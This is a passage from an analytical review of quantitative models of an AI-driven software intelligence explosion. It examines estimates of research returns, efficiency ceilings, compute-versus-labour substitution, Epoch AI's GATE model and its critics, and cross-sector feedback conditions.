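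Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, lower than all of these figures except the one for a coding AI. They reason that weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. Eth and Davidson had guessed that the doubling time of software efficiency would drop from six months to one or two months, a 3- to 6-fold speed-up.

### How far software can improve

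Because the equations diverge if r stays above 1, the model needs a limit on efficiency gains. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a brain does 10^24 FLOP of computing in 30 years of learning, and assume that developers use 10^28 FLOP to train the first AI that can automate all research. On these figures, AI training could become 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) more efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for error, they give a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

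People are not perfect learners either. The next table lists the gains that Davidson and Houlden think possible beyond human learning.

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 |
| Less time on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
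| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The first row has the clearest reasoning behind it, and the other rows are closer to guesses. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should have about 20 data points per parameter. If the rule applied to brains, a system with a better balance between size and data could reach human performance with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing.

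The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the 14 to 10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Since effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

No recorded gain comes near these figures. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a 100-fold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. But such records may be weak evidence about the ceiling, which concerns how much more a fixed amount of compute could do. They measure how much compute developers need to repeat an old result, and that amount must stop falling at some point.

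In the model, r declines by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r is 1.2 at full automation, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, which is less than two orders of magnitude of improvement if the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away. Progress slows from then on, although most of the possible improvement is still ahead. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for 72 per cent of the way to the ceiling.

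### Near the threshold

Leaving the ceiling aside, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time that the next one takes by

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

This factor is close to 1 when r is near 1. The table shows ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, with λ at 0.6. The recent pace is 1.1 log points a year.

| r | Pace after ten doublings, relative to the start | Years needed, starting at the recent pace | Years needed, starting eight times faster |
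|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

A laboratory with an r of 0.8 and an eightfold initial speed-up would finish the ten doublings about three years before one with an r of 1.2 and no speed-up, even though these two values of r lead to opposite outcomes in the long run.

The date of divergence depends just as heavily on the initial growth rate. With r at 1.2, β is 0.5 and the growth rate rises as A^0.1, so the solution diverges after 1/(0.1 × 1.1) years, or about 9. Starting eight times faster reduces this to about 1.1 years. Growth accelerates slowly for a long time before divergence, and its rate has only doubled by the time efficiency has risen 1,000-fold.

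These times also depend on λ. In the forum comment, Davidson favoured about 0.4 and thought that Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's co-authors, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. The August paper uses 0.6. At 0.4, divergence after an eightfold speed-up would take about 1.7 years instead of 1.1. The paper then halves its λ to 0.3 to allow for the role of experiments, and this slows any acceleration further.

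Progress can be fast at first even if it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case with r at 0.7 and λ at 1, in which the first doubling of software after AI takes over the research takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times better in the first ten months, which they compare to the present yearly improvement in AI from software and hardware combined. With r at 3, the same four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

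### What the simulation shows

Davidson and Houlden combined these inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation and measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. They attribute half of that progress to computing power, which the simulation holds fixed. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement at its recent rate.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
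|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent and asks readers to trust only the first digit. By its rough calculation, the model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in AI 2027.

The assumed initial speed-up explains much of this. To fit three years of progress into one, software must improve six times faster than it has recently, on average. The chance of drawing an initial speed-up of at least 6 from the chosen range is 60 per cent. Ten years of progress in one requires an average speed-up of 20, and the chance of drawing at least 20 is 17 per cent. These figures assume that the pace stays constant after the first day and that there is no ceiling. They are close to the simulated results because the runs that accelerate roughly offset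 those that slow down or reach the ceiling.

Running the paper's update rule with single values shows how each input affects the first year. These runs use an exponent of 0.3 and a ceiling of 11 years, which is equivalent to 88 doublings at the recent rate, with software doubling every three months.

| Initial speed-up | r at the start | Years of overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
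| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 11 (the ceiling) |

The estimates show no sharp threshold at r = 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 roughly doubles progress in the first year, while raising the initial speed-up from its lowest to its highest value multiplies it by six. Only extreme values of r affect progress as much as the speed-up does. With median inputs, the pace of progress never rises more than about a third above its level just after the initial speed-up, so most of the "explosion" is that initial jump.

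One common objection is that developers must train each new generation of models from scratch, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled, which took one additional doubling of software. The results changed by no more than two percentage points. With median inputs, software must double about 20 times for the pace to double once, so one more doubling makes little difference.

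In another variant, the speed-up builds gradually over five years before full automation. It starts at 10 per cent, and the early gains use up some of the easy improvements. The main conclusions also hold in this variant.

### Guesses in a formal model

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that its equations and simulation make it seem far better informed than its inputs justify. The critic asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physics hardly limits the answer. The critic said casual readers would assume that a paper about the size of an intelligence explosion had evidence about the limits that determine it.

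Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Anyone can trace how an input affects the result, or replace it with another value. Without the simulation, the paper would have relied on the same guesses, but their consequences would have been harder to see. Davidson did accept the complaint about the ceiling. The figures for it came mostly from knowledgeable people's guesses, which others reviewed, and the true uncertainty is wider than the simulation's range.

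A wider range would mainly raise the chance of very large explosions. When Davidson raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The critic's point therefore weakens the ten-year result much more than the three-year result. The three-year result depends mostly on the initial speed-up. There are several estimates of that speed-up, but they too come largely from asking a handful of researchers what they expect.

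After the discussion, Davidson added warnings to the paper, which now describes its results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement". Davidson also agreed with another reader that the model does not adequately account for training data. Much of the recent progress came from training on text that already existed, and more AI researchers could not find another existing source as large as the internet. They might produce material that teaches research skills more directly than web pages do, but the model includes no estimate of how much work that would take.

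## Separating research staff from computing power

Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter to allow for past growth in experimental compute. The right size of the cut depends on how much past progress came from researchers and how much from compute. These contributions are hard to separate using historical data because AI companies added both at the same time. At OpenAI, staff has grown by about 0.85 log points a year since November 2022 and compute by about 1.3, while the efficiency of language models has grown by about 1.1.

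The difference matters most once AI does the research. AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips if labour is the only input, but if compute is the only input, extra AI labour achieves nothing, whatever the value of r. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute is the only input and acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if compute kept growing at its past rate.

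An appendix adds human labour as a second input, and the forecasting equation stays the same if staff and compute grow at similar rates. This simplifies forecasting, but it also means that data from a period when both grew steadily cannot show which of them mattered.

### Estimates from published papers

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill first measure total research effort by counting the papers published each year in three fields of AI. This measure does not separate research staff from computing power. Since they have only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field, they use the same Bayesian method as Erdil and colleagues.

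| Field | Papers counted | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Language processing with deep learning | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Computer vision with deep learning | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. If r is calculated as a simple ratio of growth rates, a value of 1.89 means that the number of papers grew by about 0.58 log points a year, much more slowly than OpenAI's staff or compute.

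Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research. Such omissions bias r only if research in the omitted fields grew at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Adding universities to a measure based on companies would therefore lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. On the output side, they assume efficiency grew at a constant rate, although its growth may have accelerated with models that reason at length.

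Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

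That speed depends on a value of λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill themselves call this value unrealistic, but they hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent. With the same ratio but λ at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. The calculation also ignores any shortage of compute for experiments.

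### Counting compute, then holding it fixed

Ho and Whitfill's second method uses data on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. They combine the two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas function, which is the constant-elasticity function with σ equal to 1:

R = L^(1/3) · E^(2/3)

Here L is research labour and E is experimental compute. The exponents are the weights, so 1 per cent more compute raises research effort by about two thirds of a per cent. Ho and Whitfill base the weight of compute on its share of research spending, averaging two estimates. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75 per cent.

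The table shows how r falls as the calculation takes compute into account.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit staff with all progress | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Count compute as well | 1.1 / (1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 1.3) = 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Hold compute fixed | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.32 |

The last step follows from the growth equation. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A while E stays the same. Research effort then rises only as A^(1/3), and the growth rate of efficiency becomes

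g_A = A^(λ/3 − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ/3 exceeds β, which means r must be above 3, or r/3 above 1. If the number of papers tracks labour and compute together, the central estimates from paper counts also fall below this threshold. Dividing by three lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

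Faster algorithmic progress alone would not change this conclusion. Even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho later estimated, the final result would be only 0.67. Changing the weight of compute to 59 per cent moves the result to 0.40, and changing it to 75 per cent moves it to 0.23.

A much lower weight for compute would make a larger difference, and there is some reason to consider one. Spending shares measure how much each input matters only if companies can buy as much of it as they want at the going price. If good researchers are scarce and slow to hire, their share of spending understates what an additional researcher would contribute. In the survey by the team behind AI 2027, researchers typically expected to be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of their computing power. With λ at 1, this implies a weight for compute of about 0.22, because 0.1^0.22 is 0.6. The same calculation would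 then give about 0.90 with compute held fixed, close to the threshold.

The weights also help explain why Davidson and Houlden cut r by much less than Ho and Whitfill do. In a Cobb–Douglas model, holding compute fixed multiplies the staff-only r by the fraction of past growth in research effort that came from labour. Labour contributed 0.28 of the 1.15 log points in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, or about 25 per cent. It contributed 75 per cent in Davidson and Houlden's, because they give labour more weight and assume much slower growth in experiments.

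### Using prices to estimate σ

Both calculations assume that σ is 1, so that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They first worked out what a software intelligence explosion would require in each case:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the simple threshold of r = 1.
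- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as the stock of them grows.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. In their model, a σ below 1 therefore makes a software intelligence explosion very unlikely.

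Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If a company minimises the cost of its research, its ratio of compute to labour follows

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/c) + constant

where w is the wage and c the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. With σ at 2, the company uses four times as much compute per worker, so compute takes up a larger share of its budget. With σ at 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and the share of compute falls. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the two ratios is an estimate of σ.

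Whitfill and Wu assembled yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with only a few years for the last two. They took staff numbers from a business database, compute prices from rental rates for graphics chips, and training compute from Epoch AI. They took wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years from company accounts, and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They assumed that AI did no research labour before 2025, and they gave each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

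The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for errors in the underlying data raises the standard error to 0.66. Taken at face value, the estimate means that AI labour could readily replace experimental compute.

### How frontier experiments reverse the result

That estimate treats a given amount of compute as equally useful at any time. But a test on a small model may reveal little about what will work in a training run a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. This number is proportional to E/T, where T is training compute. Smaller experiments can also count, as long as their useful size stays a constant fraction of T. The equation gains one term:

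ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/c) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

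The result reverses because the two versions use different prices, which moved in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that wages stay level, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold and the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold. Compute is then ten times cheaper, but an experiment the size of the largest run is 100 times more expensive. In the actual data, the share of wages in spending fell over the period. In the first version, the explanation is that companies bought more of an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second version, the input was getting more expensive and companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they could not do without it.

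Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, any compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
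| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the second version, but the first is less stable. One change in how they calculate compute prices lowers its σ to 0.89, about one standard error below the dividing line at 1.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second version, since it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If that number had actually been constant and σ were zero, the companies would have had no reason to hire more researchers. Yet OpenAI's staff has more than doubled each year since late 2022.

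The compute figures also look too low. A reader of the study calculated that its method would put the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 combined at about $30 million, but the company spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. An undercount could affect σ only if it changed over time.

Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression changed σ, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. This test is less informative than it seems, because they calculated research compute from training compute, which puts the same series on both sides of the equation. That helps explain the second version's very close fit (an R² of 0.98). Errors in that series could also change the estimate of σ even if the first version were correct.

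Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They accept that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't think anyone knows whether experiments must grow that way. Researchers already predict some results from very small runs, and they may get better at it.

### The ceiling on speed

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how high the ceiling on research effort is when σ is below 1, using the constant-elasticity function with equal weights. If both inputs equal 1 today and compute stays at 1, research effort is

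R = [½ · L^ρ + ½]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and R approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, so adding AI researchers without adding chips could not raise research effort more than 32-fold.

| ρ | σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
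| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

Small differences in σ near 1 change the ceiling enormously but affect the early stages much less. With 1,000 times the labour, raising σ from 0.83 to 1 only triples research effort. Davidson therefore expects that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a shortage of compute would do little to slow an explosion until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

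The ceiling of 32 also depends on two assumptions that favour speed. The first is the equal weights. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute, the ceiling at the same σ is 1.5^5, or about 7.6. The second is that Davidson treats research effort as the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 8 times faster. Progress also begins to slow once research effort nears its ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find and effort can no longer grow to compensate.

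### Davidson's counterarguments

Estimates of σ from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100, but Davidson argues that AI research is less constrained. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and even one below 30 doubtful. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. This argument is based on Davidson's reasoning and conversations with AI researchers rather than on measurements. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

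Several other arguments concern what the economic data leave out. The data show what happens when firms hire more workers, whereas AI systems would also become smarter and think faster. The median estimate from eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Whitfill and Wu's estimates have the same gap, since they treat all labour as equally good.

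The economic data also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise this way in days or weeks. They could also choose whichever route to better AI needs the least compute, such as improving the tools around a model, so compute would be a bottleneck only if it limited every route.

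The argument most directly relevant to the equations is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold returns to r = 1.

But if more efficient software also reduced the compute each experiment needed in the past, research effort grew faster than Ho and Whitfill's figures imply. Adding the 1.1 log points of efficiency growth to the 1.3 for compute gives effort growth of 1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 2.4 = 1.88, so r is 1.1/1.88, or 0.58. This is higher than the 0.32 from holding the number of experiments fixed, but still well below 1.

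Sceptics can also reply that only experiments near the frontier are useful. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because developers use the same algorithms to train larger and more capable models, which cancels out the gains. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also argues that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

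The second answer is good evidence against a σ of zero for the whole field. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which produce much of the progress and may have acquired a growing share of the world's chips. It also does not rule out that a growing research staff made up for the missing experiments, in which case σ would be above zero but could still be below 1.

Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks make a software intelligence explosion less likely but do not rule it out. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

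Even with unlimited compute, other constraints might still limit the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so under it an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In reality, some discoveries must come before others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that one research team can always repeat another's work, but that the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. Trammell has proposed an equation in which research effort and the existing level of software are complements, so a surge in effort has only a limited effect. Ho and Whitfill note that this equation is harder to estimate than the original.

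### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Random assignment would remove the correlation between staff and compute that makes the historical record hard to interpret. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

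Such a trial could reveal σ by showing how the value of extra compute changes as budgets shrink. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights at the usual budget. At a hundredth of that budget, doubling a researcher's compute would raise research output by about 63 per cent if σ is 0.83, 41 per cent if it is 1, and only 5 per cent if it is 2.58. A modest trial could probably distinguish 2.58 from the other two values. Distinguishing 0.83 from 1 would take many more researchers, although that difference determines whether there is a ceiling. A short trial would also miss any gains from reorganising research around abundant labour, which Davidson expects to be large.

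A second proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This addresses the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, since σ for near-frontier experiments matters much less if small experiments are a good substitute for large ones. A full test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill also propose controlled experiments on how much of the measured software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

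METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes comparing the total costs of people and AI agents, including compute for experiments and for running the agents, to find the budget at which people become better value than agents. This would show how cheaply AI labour can replace human labour on such a task, but results from small models cannot establish whether frontier research needs frontier-sized experiments.

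AI companies could also provide evidence without running experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experimental compute and compute for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a similar breakdown that also includes spending on data. Figures for several companies and years would give a firmer basis for the weight of two thirds, which Ho and Whitfill derived largely from one company's budget for a single year.

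## Models of the whole economy

Holding the stock of chips fixed shows what better software could do by itself, but companies that profit from AI would buy more chips. AI systems that do useful work raise output, and some of the extra output can pay for chips, factories and research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this economic feedback loop could ease bottlenecks by funding more computing power and data.

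Two models include the loop. Epoch AI's GATE simulates how the world would invest in AI if it planned well, and a 2026 paper by Davidson and three co-authors derives a general condition for acceleration. Models of the wider economy need parameters based on data from times when it grew by only a few per cent a year.

### How GATE works

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, starts in 2025 and has three modules. The first turns spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute.

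The second module turns effective compute into automation. AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the start. By default, this share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, and reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5. Letting a model think for longer can make up for at most a 300-fold shortfall in training compute. Compute not used to train models is used to run "digital workers", which the third module combines with people and ordinary capital to produce output.

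At each moment, an imaginary social planner divides the output between consumption, chips, both kinds of research and ordinary capital to give a representative household the greatest benefit over time. The benefit of consumption a year away counts for 5 per cent less. Davidson set the growth of AI spending by judgement in his 2023 model, whereas in GATE it follows from the expected gains. But the planner knows in advance that full automation is possible and how much compute it takes.

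In GATE's default cost formula, adding as many chips in a year as already exist costs ten times as much as it would without frictions. This increase looks too steep, because the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. By the same formula, that growth should have cost about 21 times the normal price, yet FLOP per dollar kept improving. Chip-makers may have avoided some of the cost by switching existing factories to AI chips.

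### Where GATE's parameters come from

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Capital and labour in the wider economy |
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | – | Chess, computer vision and other fields |
| Returns to hardware research (r) | 5.2 | – | Davidson's 2023 estimate |
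| Largest possible software gain | 10,000-fold | 50 to 10^8 | Image recognition, brains, past progress |
| Time to expand chip production | 2 years | 1 to 4 | Construction times of 635 chip factories |
| Yearly loss of chips | 30% | – | Failures in one supercomputer |

The elasticity comes from a 2019 analysis by Knoblach and colleagues, which estimates a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87 for the aggregate economy. *GATE* converts both ends of this range to ρ, which gives −1.22 and −0.15, and uses a value near the middle, −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity (σ) of 0.61.

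GATE's training requirement seems to mix two baselines. Cotra stated requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and its explanation of the requirement includes no conversion. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, the requirement should be about 240 times lower, which would make full automation arrive earlier.

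The returns to research in the table also overstate how much efficiency improves with spending in the simulation. GATE measures research effort in dollars, and doubling a research budget buys much less than twice the research labour. GATE therefore multiplies the λ of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess by 0.35, which gives 0.14, and leaves β unchanged. As a result, a doubling of cumulative spending yields only 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, doublings of software efficiency, and about 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency.

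That discount is reasonable while the money goes to scarce human researchers. Once AI does the research, the number of AI researchers grows roughly in proportion to the budget, and with each gain in efficiency the same budget buys more of them. GATE includes neither effect, so its equation for research still describes research done by people.

### What the simulations show

With default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth an enormous investment. Growth exceeds 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. It exceeds 30 per cent, a common threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

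These results are implausible as forecasts. In GATE's own inputs, actual spending on compute is about $0.2 trillion a year, less than a hundredth of what the planner chooses. Potlogea and Ho consider the predicted growth of 23 per cent in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that are more useful for general patterns than for exact figures.

The main parameters affect the results in different ways:

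- Effective labour can grow much more before full automation if σ is higher. With σ at 0.61, automating half of all tasks multiplies effective labour by at most 5.8. At the upper limit of 0.83, the most is 64. Potlogea and Ho report that even much lower values of σ usually fail to prevent a large acceleration.
- The gap between the compute needed for the first new automation and for full automation determines how abruptly growth rises. A narrow gap produces a sudden jump.
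- Ignoring most of the benefits of research barely changes the initial investment. In this variant, GATE counts only a tenth of research spending, but with λ at 0.14 that lowers the resulting growth in efficiency by only 28 per cent.
- Doubt among investors has a larger effect. Combining the previous change with a 50 per cent chance that automation stops at 30 per cent of tasks reduces initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output.

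Potlogea and Ho also combined both of these changes with a rule that workers can never switch tasks. In this version of the model, the economy grew by 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between predicted and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally be evidence against GATE. They acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. For example, it assumes that software can replace workers in every task, although physical work also requires robots. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

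### Greenblatt's review

Epoch AI published Ryan Greenblatt's critical review of the GATE paper. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent about three hours on the paper, skipping or skimming some sections. Greenblatt thought it modelled the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier work had, but objected to "fatal assumptions" about how AI systems improve as researchers and whether they could speed up factory construction. In Greenblatt's view, these assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or more capable than people. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation.

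GATE's treatment of research supports the objection, since better AI never makes research spending more productive in the model. Greenblatt also pointed out that the model does not set aside compute for experiments, which may use more compute than training. The paper does address one of the review's questions, about diminishing returns, by making software progress slow to zero as efficiency approaches its limit.

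Potlogea and Ho concede much of Greenblatt's criticism, though they do not name him. They consider a software intelligence explosion, as people usually imagine it, impossible in GATE because it would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000 per cent a year. They note that some critics find GATE too aggressive and others too conservative, and they recommend moderate confidence in explosive growth. However, criticism from both sides does not show that the model's errors cancel out, and the known omission makes AI research too slow in GATE.

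### Sectors that help one another

GATE's growth comes from accumulating digital workers and capital. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that this accumulation alone would greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when automating research would be enough. In their model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research.

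Whether growth accelerates in the model depends on feedback strengths. The feedback strength from hardware to software, for example, is the percentage by which software eventually improves when hardware improves by 1 per cent and research effort responds. For a single sector in which AI does all the research, the feedback strength is r. With several sectors, the feedback strengths form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which gains multiply from one round of feedback to the next, once the mix of gains across sectors stops changing.

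Suppose software and hardware each have a feedback of 0.7 on themselves and 0.4 on each other. The table shows the effects of a 1 per cent improvement in software over three rounds of feedback.

| Round | Software alone | Software, linked to hardware | Hardware | Total for the linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.40% | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 0.65% | 0.56% | 1.21% |
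| 3 | 0.34% | 0.68% | 0.65% | 1.33% |

Gains in software alone die away, but gains across the two sectors together grow by 10 per cent each round, because the largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4), or 1.1. For this growth to happen, each sector must help the other. If hardware research gained nothing from better software, the product under the square root would be zero and the eigenvalue would be 0.7, however much better chips helped software.

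Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors produced a singularity within six years, meaning that growth diverged.

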